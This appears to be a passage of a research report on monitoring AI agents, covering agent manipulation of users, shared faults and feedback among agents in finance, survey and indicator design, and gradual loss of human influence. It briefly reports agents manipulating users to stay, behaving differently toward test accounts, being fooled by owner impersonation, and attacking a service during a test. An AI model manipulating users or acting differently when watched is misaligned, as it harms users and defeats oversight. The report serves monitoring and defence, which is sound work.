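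In other respects, this kind of manipulation is easier to detect than the others. Owners can decide in advance who may give the agent instructions, so a monitor doesn't have to judge whether a message was honest persuasion. If an applicant tells the bank's agent that they are its compliance manager, the bank's software can check whether the message came from that manager's account. This check won't help if someone who is allowed to use the agent deceives it, such as an applicant who lies about their income.

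Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures exist and didn't estimate how often they occur. The software was at an early stage, the agents had wide permissions, and the researchers were trying to break them. The agents resisted some attempts, including several to make them spread harmful instructions to other agents. But several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded, so an owner shouldn't conclude much from a single passed test.

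### Which signals could give an early warning?

Complaints are the easiest signal for a company to collect. Their main weakness is that victims seldom report successful manipulation, because they don't know it has happened. Hackenburg and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They found a correlation of 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

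Complaints can mislead a company because they are better at revealing clumsy manipulation than subtle manipulation. In the goodbye experiment, the hint kept people longest and drew the fewest negative reactions, while the refusal to let them go drew the most. A company that removed whichever replies annoyed people would keep its most effective tactic.

Returns and cancelled subscriptions can point to manipulation even when customers don't realise they were manipulated. A shop could compare how often customers return or cancel purchases made through its AI assistant with how often they do so for the same products bought without it. If customers return or cancel 8% of purchases made through the assistant and 5% of the others, the difference is worth investigating, although the assistant may attract customers who are less sure about buying.

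The main weakness of this signal is that people reverse a purchase only if they come to regret it. Someone who still believes a false claim about a food supplement will keep taking the supplement. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with Claude lower after acting against their own values, but not after acting on a false belief. People may also come to regret a purchase only after the refund deadline.

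A panel of volunteers could reveal changes in belief that nobody complains about. Researchers would ask the same people about the same subjects every month and record which AI systems they use. But a panel can't distinguish changes caused by manipulation from those caused by honest persuasion or the news. Akbulut and colleagues have this problem even in a controlled experiment, so they call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy".

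Panels also need to be large or surveyed soon after the event. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and researchers compare a group that talked to a persuasive AI with one that didn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting the immediate effect of 12.9 points, they would need about 60 people in each group. For the 1.9 points that remained months later, they would need about 2,700. If only a tenth of the first group had talked to the AI, that remaining effect would average 0.19 points, and each group would need about 270,000 people. Results from one country also may not apply elsewhere, since Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US.

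Test accounts can give the earliest warning, because they can reveal manipulation before any real user has been manipulated. A regulator or researcher could open accounts, follow a script and record how an agent behaves, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. Repeating the test after every update would show whether manipulative replies had become more common. The tester could also vary the script, for example to see whether an agent puts more pressure on someone who mentions being lonely.

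The main weakness of test accounts is that an agent may treat them differently from real people. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in those with real participants, so a test may exaggerate the problem. A test may also understate the problem if the manipulation begins only after months of conversation, or if a company recognises the test accounts. Test accounts also can't be persuaded of anything, so they measure only how often an agent tries to manipulate.

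A provider can test whether a suspected tactic works by removing it for a random half of its users and comparing how long the two groups stay, what they buy and what they later regret. The trial doesn't depend on complaints, and random assignment should even out other differences between the groups. But many companion apps earn more when people stay longer, so the companies best placed to run the trial have a reason not to publish the result.

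## What weaknesses arise when many agents act at once?

An agent that passes every check at its own company can still contribute to a failure involving hundreds of other agents. The agents may share a fault, react to one another, or together overload a service designed for people.

### Shared faults

Suppose 100 firms each run an agent that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails per day, and five or more fail on the same day about once a year. The chance of fifty failing on the same day is about 6 × 10⁻⁷².

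If all 100 firms instead use one model with a fault that appears on 1% of days, all 100 agents fail together on three or four days a year. The average across all firms is still one failure a day, and each firm still has three or four bad days a year, so a firm can't tell from its own records whether the others fail at the same time. But customers can no longer turn to another firm when their own is in trouble.

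Shared faults are well documented in ordinary software. In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) cites the disruption caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. She wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than they have so far.

The evidence about AI is less direct. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, cites a working paper on ChatGPT outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that the outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that so many investors use the same chatbot that an outage can affect a market.

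An outage is the easiest shared fault to notice because everything stops. In a still hypothetical case, agents at twelve banks could all accept the same forged utility bill, and the fault would be harder to notice because the banks' systems would keep running.

### Feedback between agents

Feedback occurs when one agent's action changes the conditions that other agents respond to. For example, an agent might sell shares when their price falls, to limit its owner's losses. The sale lowers the price a little further, which may lead other agents to sell.

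Suppose every 1% fall causes sales that lower the price by another *k*%. If *k* is below 1, an initial 1% fall leads to a total fall of (1 + *k* + *k*² + ...)%, or 1/(1 − *k*)%. The total is 2% if *k* is 0.5 and 10% if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until something stops it, such as new buyers or a trading halt. The value of *k* depends on how many agents follow similar rules, which no single owner knows.

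In the "flash crash" of 2010, high-frequency trading algorithms reacted to one another and contributed to a 15-minute collapse in the US stock market. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, puts the cost at about $1 trillion, although share prices recovered most of the loss the same day. Those algorithms weren't language-model agents. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that traders were not yet widely using generative AI to trade autonomously. The evidence for this kind of feedback among language-model agents comes from simulations.

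### Services built for people

Many services rely on people being slow. A bank can lend out most of its deposits because customers rarely all want their money on the same day and have to order each transfer themselves. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports Barr's warning that agents could change this. An agent might notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs of trouble at the bank, and move its owner's money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a bank run could unfold in minutes.

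Suppose a bank has £10 billion in deposits and can pay out £2 billion at once. If worried customers withdraw 5% of the deposits each day, the bank has four days to find more cash. If customers with 30% of the deposits have agents that check for trouble every few minutes, those agents could withdraw £3 billion before the bank's managers have met, even though each agent is serving its owner well.

No such run has been reported. Barr said that large banks already find agents trying to act in customers' accounts without any way to verify the customer's consent, but he gave no figures. The overloads seen so far are much smaller. OpenAI's agents made one of its internal servers unavailable and left a German wiki's moderators with pages to delete, but neither disrupted an essential public service.

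### Experiments with markets of agents

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested how AI investors behave when they have a reason to withdraw their money before others do. Their simulated investors held shares in a mutual fund and had to decide whether to redeem them (sell them back to the fund). Redemptions can force a fund to sell assets at a loss, which hurts the investors who stay. An investor may therefore want to leave a sound fund only because others might leave first.

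Some of the investors used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. Others were language models that reasoned about a description of the situation. The researchers varied the economic fundamentals, the underlying conditions that determine whether staying invested makes sense.

The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the fundamentals were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which one bad experience leads to lasting avoidance, as when someone who burns a hand on a stove avoids cold stoves too. A program that loses money by staying lowers its estimate of that action's value and stops choosing it, so it never gets the data that would show staying usually pays.

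The language models never redeemed when the fundamentals were strong. When conditions were middling, some redeemed and others stayed, and it was hard to predict how many would redeem. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* explains that they failed to coordinate because they formed different beliefs about what the others would do.

This result suggests that more AI doesn't always mean more herding. Language-model agents might make unjustified runs less likely, while making it harder for a fund to judge how much cash it needs. Cook (2025), another Federal Reserve governor, similarly argues in *A Policymaker’s View Of Financial Stability* that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability. But the experiment used a deliberately simple game. Real investors' agents would have different instructions and sources of news, and might communicate. SIPRI describes another experiment in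 which groups of language models developed shared conventions without central coordination, so agents that disagree at first may come to agree.

Breeden says that the Bank of England is working on larger simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features could cause agents to herd. Outside finance, SIPRI says that nothing currently requires or enables AI laboratories to test how their agents interact with other laboratories' agents, so it proposes neutral environments for such tests.

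### Measuring concentration

If regulators know each provider's market share, they can estimate how many firms a shared fault could affect before one occurs. They square the shares and add them up to get the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is.

Suppose 1,000 deployers rent their models from three providers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The concentration index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, which is also roughly the chance that two randomly chosen deployers use the same provider. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of providers, which is how many equally large providers would produce the same concentration. Here it is about 2.6, so the deployers are much less independent than their number suggests. If the shares shifted to 70%, 20% and 10%, the effective number would fall to about 1.9.

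In surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which the Financial Stability Board summarises, the top three model providers accounted for 18% of the providers that firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. These totals only put bounds on the index. However the three divided their share, there were at least 16 effective providers in 2022 and at most 16 in 2024. Concentration therefore almost certainly rose, though these figures count how often firms named a provider, not how much they used it, and they cover all kinds of AI model.

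The index misses anything that supposedly separate providers have in common. Suppose the two largest of the three providers run their models on the same cloud host, and all 1,000 deployers check names with the same sanctions company:

| What deployers share | Shares | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Cloud host | 80%, 20% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
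| Sanctions search | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The first row alone would make the system look safer than it is. In the UK surveys, the top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use, a much larger share than the top three model providers had. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes if their training data overlap, a concern Barr has raised, and market shares would not show this risk.

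The index can also exaggerate the danger. Two firms that use the same model may give it different instructions, or be able to switch to another model within an hour. Unless regulators weight firms by size, the index counts a village credit union the same as a national bank. The Financial Stability Board suggests tracking the share of the sector's assets held by institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI services, which would partly address this.

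### What financial authorities can see

Finance has the most developed plans for tracking such weaknesses. The Financial Stability Board's report lists indicators for AI adoption and several vulnerabilities, and compares them with the data authorities already collect. It draws on a survey from early 2025, with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

| Subject | Examples of suggested indicators | Data that authorities had |
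|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | Inventories of AI uses; share of institutions using AI; patents and job advertisements | The most data: surveys of firms in most jurisdictions, plus public sources |
| Dependence on outside providers | Critical services that rely on one provider; cost and time of switching | Many ask about outside AI services, but few about how critical they are |
| Correlated markets | Institutions using each common model or data source; links between AI use and price movements; autonomy of trading models | Very few collect anything, and no direct measure exists |
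| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks; incidents inside firms and at their suppliers | Many collect reports of cyber incidents, but struggle to separate those involving AI |
| Model risk and governance | Share of AI in firms' lists of models; problems found by supervisors; degree of automation | Many survey firms about their controls, and supervisors discuss them with individual firms |
| Fraud and disinformation | Cases involving generated content; customer complaints | The survey summary gives no separate findings |

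The row on correlated markets is the weakest and also the most relevant to feedback. Measuring these correlations directly would require data on how AI models interact or results from stress tests, and the Financial Stability Board says neither is available. It also found little empirical evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect markets, but this is only mildly reassuring because almost nobody collects the relevant data.

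Fewer than half of the authorities collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. An annual survey can show a growing reliance on one provider, but it can't detect a run that lasts an afternoon. Firms also use different definitions. When they modify a supplier's model, some report it as an outside model and others as their own.

Central banks have followed up in 2026 mainly with warnings and plans, none of which supplies the missing measure of correlation. In June, Breeden said that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Euronext notes that the Bank had previously insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. In July, the International Monetary Fund urged regulators to develop better tools for monitoring AI systems that many institutions share, according to Business Today's *AI could become the next financial shock*.

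Concern has grown faster than the data. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November stability report named AI as a salient risk. But their worries included cyberattacks, the debt that finances AI and a possible fall in share prices, so the figure is weak evidence about the risks of agents acting together.

### Who could intervene?

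Outside finance, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August, has the most detailed framework. It divides deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share, because this determines who can fix a problem.

Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent and can stop them all. An example is a bank whose document-reading agent passes cases to its account-opening agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. A bank there can withdraw its own agent but can't inspect a supplier's. In "open environments", agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority, and failures can emerge across a whole population of agents.

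Reid and colleagues also separate the conditions that make a failure more likely (risk factors) from the failure itself (the failure mode). For the forged utility bill, the risk factor is that twelve banks use one model, and the failure mode is that all twelve accept the forgery. A prevention control might have some of the banks check documents with a different model. A recovery control would detect and freeze the accounts, and an assurance control would test whether these controls work. All three rely on foundational controls such as shared records and ways to identify agents.

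The framework makes it easier to see which risks no single party is responsible for. Any of the twelve banks can freeze its own accounts, but none can make the others use a different model. Reid and colleagues identify these gaps in responsibility but don't recommend policies to fill them. They also warn that a failure can spread faster than people can intervene, so they want oversight to rely more on automatic limits.

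Most of these problems haven't arisen yet. Reid and colleagues spoke with a selection of companies and concluded in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately build systems of connected agents, apart from coding tools that split a task among several agents. However, agents can create feedback without being deliberately connected. The depositors' agents in a bank run could all respond to the same news, or to the effects of each other's withdrawals, without ever exchanging a message.

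### What a system-level monitor needs

To detect a weakness across many companies, someone has to combine their logs, which requires information that the logs may lack.

Monitoring many agents at once requires a common clock. Suppose bank A records that its agent sold a bond at 09:14:07.2, and bank B records a sale at 09:14:07.4. B seems to have reacted to A, but if B's clock is half a second fast, B sold first. Such errors make little difference for events that unfold over a day, but a feedback loop between agents may be over in seconds, and an investigator who gets the order wrong will blame the wrong agent.

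The records also need to use the same identifiers for whatever the agents have in common, including the model version, cloud host and main tools. Suppose each of the twelve banks finds three suspicious accounts in a week, too few to worry about. If the combined records link all 36 to the same model update, the provider can withdraw it. An identifier for each agent would show which agents took part, but it would reveal the common cause only if it were linked to these details.

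Finally, someone has to pool the data, though the banks may not need to share customers' records. For some purposes, daily totals are enough. In the earlier example, the average is one failure a day whether the 100 agents fail independently or all at once, but the totals vary very differently. If *n* firms each fail on a share *p* of days, and the average correlation between any two firms is *ρ*, the variance of the daily total is

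*V* = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

With 100 firms and a 1% failure rate, *V*, the variance in the number of failures, is 0.99 if the firms fail independently and 99 if they always fail together. A variance of about 11 would imply a correlation of 0.1 between firms. Two firms comparing their failures might not notice a correlation this low, but it makes the variance about eleven times what it would be if the firms failed independently.

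Totals can miss a serious shared fault if it is rare. If all the firms share a model that fails on 1% of days, there is a 40% chance that a 90-day quarter will include no failures. A regulator would then see a perfect record, whereas independent agents with the same failure rate would have produced about 90 failures. The monitor should therefore also record which firms rely on the same model, cloud host and tools, since this reveals their shared dependence before anything fails. Simulations and joint tests could then suggest how severe a shared failure might be.

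### Are trading halts enough?

Exchanges can already pause trading when prices move too sharply. The best argument for relying on these halts is that they respond to the price whether agents, older algorithms or frightened people are selling, so an exchange doesn't need a new monitor for each technology. Most of the financial authorities that the Financial Stability Board interviewed also prefer rules that apply to any technology. Oezcan (2025), of the Board's secretariat, told a seminar that existing frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities, but acknowledged gaps in the data.

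This argument is persuasive for a sudden crash on an exchange. A halt interrupts the feedback and gives people time to look for errors. It is less useful if they can't find out what went wrong, because if many traders' agents share a fault, the same agents may start selling again when the market reopens. Investigators would need pooled records to make good use of the halt.

The argument doesn't extend to weaknesses outside exchanges. When twelve banks accept the same forgery, there is no price change to trigger a pause. Deposits don't trade on an exchange, and a bank that blocks withdrawals may confirm the fear that caused the run. Deposit insurance gives customers less reason to withdraw in a panic, but it wouldn't stop an agent from moving their money to get a better interest rate. Barr wants banks to verify the customer's consent for each action and to set technical limits on what an agent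 can do. Such limits could slow a run, though they would also delay customers with good reasons to move their money.

Backup arrangements can have the same weakness as the systems they protect. Breeden raises the possibility of letting one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine's banks have planned to do since 2022. That would help if a cyberattack disabled a single bank, but much less if the second bank's agents ran on the same faulty model.

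Breeden also asks whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Authorities could stop all trading without knowing who is using which model, but that would also shut out everyone whose systems still work. To stop only the faulty agents, they would need to know which agents share the fault, and few authorities currently collect that information.

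## Why are societal effects hard to measure, and how early can a warning come?

Even regulators who know which banks share a model may not know whether staff and customers are becoming easier to harm. NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, leaves societal indicators out of its scope, but it is still useful here because people who monitor single AI systems already face several of the difficulties of measuring societal effects.

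### What practitioners told NIST

NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 for 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a wider consortium. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table applies these categories to the bank's account-opening agent.

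| Category | Question | Possible measure at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of applications decided correctly |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Hours of downtime |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for people? | Whether officers understand its reasons |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Documents with hidden instructions |
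| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Accounts opened without a sanctions search |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether wrong rejections fall mostly on recent immigrants |

The last category is the least settled. Workshop participants asked how to define impact and how to tell whether some groups suffer more than others. Incident logs are of limited help, because a harm may affect thousands of people without being noticeable in any one case. If the agent adds ten minutes to each of 100,000 applications, the applicants lose almost 17,000 hours, but probably nobody reports an incident.

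### Why a change in an indicator can mislead

Rao and colleagues note that "AI incident" has no clear definition and that each incident database has its own criteria. Suppose one fault leads the bank's agent to reject 300 honest applicants. One database might record a single incident, another 300, and a third none because no newspaper covered the rejections. A researcher who combined the three could find a trend that reflects only differences in how they count.

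An indicator also needs a baseline from before agents spread. Suppose a government tests adults in 2027 and finds that 60% can complete a tax return unaided. If it never ran the test before, it can't tell whether the figure has fallen from 80% or risen from 50%. Errors in old paper returns might help, but they came only from people who chose to file on paper.

Even with a baseline, it can be hard to find people whom agents haven't affected. Suppose a job seeker used to send 20 applications for each job offer. Agents then make applying so easy that everyone, including people who don't use an agent, has to send 100. A comparison of users with non-users would show no difference, although both are worse off. Researchers could compare regions where agents spread early with regions where they spread late, but only until the late regions catch up.

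Even when AI doesn't affect non-users, they may be a poor comparison group because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. Suppose a companion app has no effect on loneliness, but lonely people are more likely to use it. Of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely, and 30% of them use the app, compared with 10% of the others. The app then has 140 users, of whom 60, or 43%, are lonely. Among the 860 non-users, 140, or 16%, are lonely. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that the app makes people lonely. Researchers can reduce this bias by following the same people from before they start using the app, and reduce it further by randomly assigning access.

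The AI may also change during the study. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment rose, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, so the new models may have contributed, but the researchers can't separate their effect from changes among the users. A provider could learn more by keeping a random group of users on the old model for a few months.

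Finally, companies may learn to improve the number without reducing the harm. Workshop participants called this problem Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down once people use it for control. If a regulator tracks the share of rejections that a person has approved, the bank can report 100% by having an officer click "approve" every few seconds. A better indicator would also include how many planted errors the officer catches, as long as the bank can't tell which cases are tests.

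Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easiest to get. Monitoring AI agents could therefore reveal a lot about programmers but very little about people who care for elderly relatives.

### How many people a survey needs

Random variation can hide a real change if the sample is too small. Suppose researchers survey two separate random samples, one before and one after a possible change. If the true share rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of people they need in each survey is approximately

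*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

With the value 7.85, the researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power), using a two-sided test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

In the UK AI Security Institute's survey of 2,028 people, 4% used AI for emotional purposes daily. If the institute repeated the survey at the same size, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise to 5%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would take about 6,700 people in each survey. With 2,028 people, the share would have to reach about 5.9% for the same chance.

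Surveying the same people twice would help, because much of the variation between individuals cancels out. If the correlation between people's first and second answers were 0.7, about 2,000 people would be enough. But they would have to stay in the study, and those who drop out may be the ones whose use has changed most.

Researchers need far larger samples to measure changes in rare effects. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, a survey of 2,028 people would find about three who were affected. To detect a rise to 0.20%, researchers would need about 110,000 people in each survey.

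A provider with 800 million weekly users needs data on only about one in 7,000 of them to reach that sample size, so rare, severe effects are likely to show up first in provider data. In 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on a distorted view of reality in 0.048% (roughly 720) and signs that users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values in 0.018% (roughly 270). A random sample of 2,028 conversations would contain about one of the first kind and probably none of the second.

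But provider data has its own bias. Someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so, so Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low. Anyone who switches providers disappears from the data. Counting conversations instead of people also gives heavy users more weight.

A larger sample doesn't fix any of these problems. Because false positives matter so much when an effect is rare, a larger sample can even make a change of classifier look like a convincing trend.

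Researchers could use provider data to decide whom to survey. If heavy users are ten times as likely to be affected, so that their rate rises from 1.5% to 2.0%, a survey of heavy users needs about 11,000 people instead of 110,000. It would miss lighter users who are harmed, but it could cover sleep, friendships and work, which users may not mention in their conversations.

### How much time a warning leaves

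A warning is useful only if people can act on it before the harm. Lead time is the date of the harm minus the date when protection is in place, so it is negative if protection comes after the harm.

Suppose officers at several banks start to lose the ability to check applications by hand. The delay before anyone is better protected might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
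| Collection | Banks run a quarterly drill without agents and report the results | Up to 3 months |
| Confirmation | They repeat the drill to rule out an unusually bad day | 3 months |
| Decision | The regulator consults the banks and sets a minimum standard | 2 months |
| Response | Banks hire and train staff | 6 months |

The total time from the start of the decline to protection is up to 14 months. If a long outage comes 18 months after the decline begins, the lead time is at least four months. With annual drills, collection and confirmation could take up to a year each, raising the total to up to 32 months. Protection could then arrive as much as 14 months after the outage began.

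Nobody knows when an outage will happen, so a regulator has to estimate the probability of one. If a long outage has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of one is about 12% during a 14-month delay and about 24% during a 32-month delay.

More frequent measurement helps only if people act on the results. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert two weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue and lost that time at the decision stage. The banks take longest at the response stage, which they could shorten by keeping a list of retired officers willing to return.

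Some harms have no single date. If staff lose skill gradually, someone has to choose a threshold for when the harm has occurred, such as the point at which officers miss a quarter of forged documents when working without the agent. A warning's lead time then depends partly on that choice.

### Acting on a weak signal or waiting for a strong one

An early signal is usually weaker because there has been less time to collect evidence. A regulator that can interview 1,700 people a quarter would need a year to interview 6,700. Waiting makes a mistake less likely, but by then less of the harm can still be prevented.

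Suppose a regulator sees an early signal that has a 20% chance of reflecting a real problem. If the problem is real, acting now will prevent £10 million of harm. In a year, the regulator will know whether it is real, but by then action will prevent only £3 million. If action costs £1 million at either time, acting now has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = £1 million. Waiting has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × (3 − 1) = £0.4 million. Waiting becomes the better choice once action costs more than £1.75 million.

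A regulator can therefore respond in steps. A weak signal may justify asking banks to repeat a drill or keep a few experienced staff on call, and a stronger one may justify restricting what the agent does. Some restraint is necessary, because an organisation that tests 40 indicators each quarter at the 5% level will get an average of two false alarms per quarter if nothing has changed.

Drug regulators have long faced this problem. Clinical trials are often too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators collect reports from doctors and patients after approval. They often don't know how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported, but they can compare the share of reports that mention a given side effect across drugs. The same method could be applied to AI. For example, 60 of 2,000 complaints about one shopping assistant (3%) might mention an invented deadline, compared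 with 500 of 100,000 complaints about others (0.5%). That share is six times as high, which could reflect a real difference or a recent news story, so it is only a reason to investigate.

In July 1999, US health authorities suspended use of a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of a type of bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Further studies supported the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Acting on 15 reports made sense partly because the pause was reversible and rotavirus killed few children in the United States. In countries where rotavirus killed many, a pause could have caused more deaths than the side effect.

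Fast indicators can be wrong, as epidemic surveillance shows. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, well before doctors' reports were available. In early 2013 it estimated about twice as much flu as official surveillance found, and researchers later pointed to changes in Google's search engine as a likely cause. Conversation data could become inaccurate in a similar way when a provider changes its model. Selected clinics also report flu-like illness to health authorities every week, even when there is no epidemic. These reports are slower than search data, but they provide a baseline and a way to check the faster indicator.

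The comparison with medicine has limits. A doctor can diagnose a bowel obstruction, but no comparable test exists for dependence on an agent. Each batch of a vaccine should also be the same as the last, while a provider may update an agent several times during a study.

### How well a society can cope

The same failure can do much more harm in one place than in another. Suppose agents schedule appointments at half the clinics in each of two countries, and a shared fault stops them all. In one country, receptionists have printed schedules and spare telephone lines, so clinics reopen the next morning. In the other, clinics have neither, so patients wait for weeks. Counting only the agents would make the two countries look equally vulnerable.

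Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators that take this difference into account. Their framework, SCAF, separates three things:

- **Vulnerability** means background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. This is narrower than the meaning of societal vulnerability used so far, which also includes a poor ability to cope.
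- **Coping capacity** means what helps immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and incident response.
- **Adaptive capacity** means longer-term measures, such as training security workers or setting standards for critical infrastructure.

An assessor first defines the risk and the conditions that affect it, then chooses measurable substitutes for those conditions. The data can come from statistics, expert judgement or questionnaires. Some substitutes are rough. For example, Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the number of GitHub users in a country could indicate how many cybersecurity professionals it has.

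The researchers tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could be used for weapons, and government cybersecurity. But they had no standard for how resilient Australia should be, and many of their sources were international rankings, where a country can rise because others get worse. Much of the data was also out of date, and they didn't attempt an overall score.

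Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI but found the definitions too undeveloped. They left dependence, loss of skill and AI failures in financial markets for future work. The Australian trial therefore provides little evidence about the weaknesses most relevant to agents.

An August 2026 extension deals with agents, but it assesses companies instead of countries. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) ask how a company's decisions affect other people's ability to withstand failures. Their 16 indicators draw mainly on recommendations from the University of California, Berkeley. Four concern vulnerability, such as how much agents may do without approval; four concern coping, such as whether someone can stop an agent quickly; and eight concern adaptation, such as outside testing.

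Simons and colleagues then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant excerpts. Microsoft's coverage was strongest on safety measures that fitted its products, such as agent identities and security tools. It was weaker on commitments that could cost the company money or limit its freedom, such as fixed limits on dangerous capabilities and compensation for people its agents harm. In the documents, Microsoft also promotes a move from assistants to more autonomous "digital workers", which Simons and colleagues see as increasing society's exposure.

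Counting excerpts can exaggerate a company's commitments. Error remediation had 15 excerpts, among the highest totals, but Microsoft generally used "remediation" to mean fixing computer systems rather than helping people who had been harmed. The paper is also inconsistent about stopping agents, because the documents don't cover rapid intervention according to its discussion, but its table of evidence includes automated containment and checks that stop risky actions.

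The method measures what a company discloses, which may differ from what it does. A company could improve its profile by publishing more documents. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify Microsoft's practices or generalise from one company. They suggest checking whether different people would code the excerpts the same way, and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents. Until someone does these checks, the indicators are more useful for deciding what to ask a company than for ranking companies.

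### Measuring a gradual loss of influence

The hardest effect to measure may be a slow decline in people's influence over their society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without a sudden AI takeover. Governments and companies currently need people's work and cooperation, which gives people some influence over them. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that influence could weaken, and so could the influence people have through voting and consumer choice.

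Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political measures, but acknowledge that there is no external reference point for interpreting them. Economic growth could also hide the problem, because people may have more to spend but less say in what happens.

The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of it and identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as one of their shared assumptions. If progress stalls, a trend that looks alarming today may level off. Measurement could show whether people are losing influence in particular institutions, but it can't settle whether the whole scenario will happen.

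*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement is enough to settle a decision, and it is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to do so.

Suppose a bank's credit committee has five members and decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten possible ones. As agents replace people, the composition changes:

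| Agents on the committee | Minimal coalitions with only people | Minimal coalitions with only agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

When agents hold two of the five seats, the three people can still decide alone if they all agree. A third agent leaves people with two seats, so they can no longer win a vote without an agent's support. Counting seats alone would not show how important that change is.

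The count of coalitions would miss an agent that influenced the committee by choosing which options its members saw. If an agent reduced 200 loan applications to ten, five human members could still make every final decision. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this agenda control and describes it as "practically invisible" because people wouldn't know about the excluded options. The bank could test for it by giving the committee a random sample of excluded applications and seeing how many the members would have approved.

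Detecting slow changes also requires comparisons over many years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control until after they have given up authority, and suggests tracking them over time. Suppose officers overturn 10% of an agent's decisions in the first year, and the share falls by one percentage point a year. A regulator that samples 1,000 decisions annually would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the fall from one year to the next. After five years the share would have halved, and a comparison with the first year would almost certainly show the decline.

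Even then, the cause may be that the agent has improved, as with any override rate. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes a similar objection to measures of AI adoption, which don't distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer who uses AI to write all their code may be able to build more of what they want. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews and planted errors. One reply points out that planted errors test only the failures someone expected, and that a person who spots an error may still fail to act because of liability or slow procedures.

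Each of these indicators can therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real loss:

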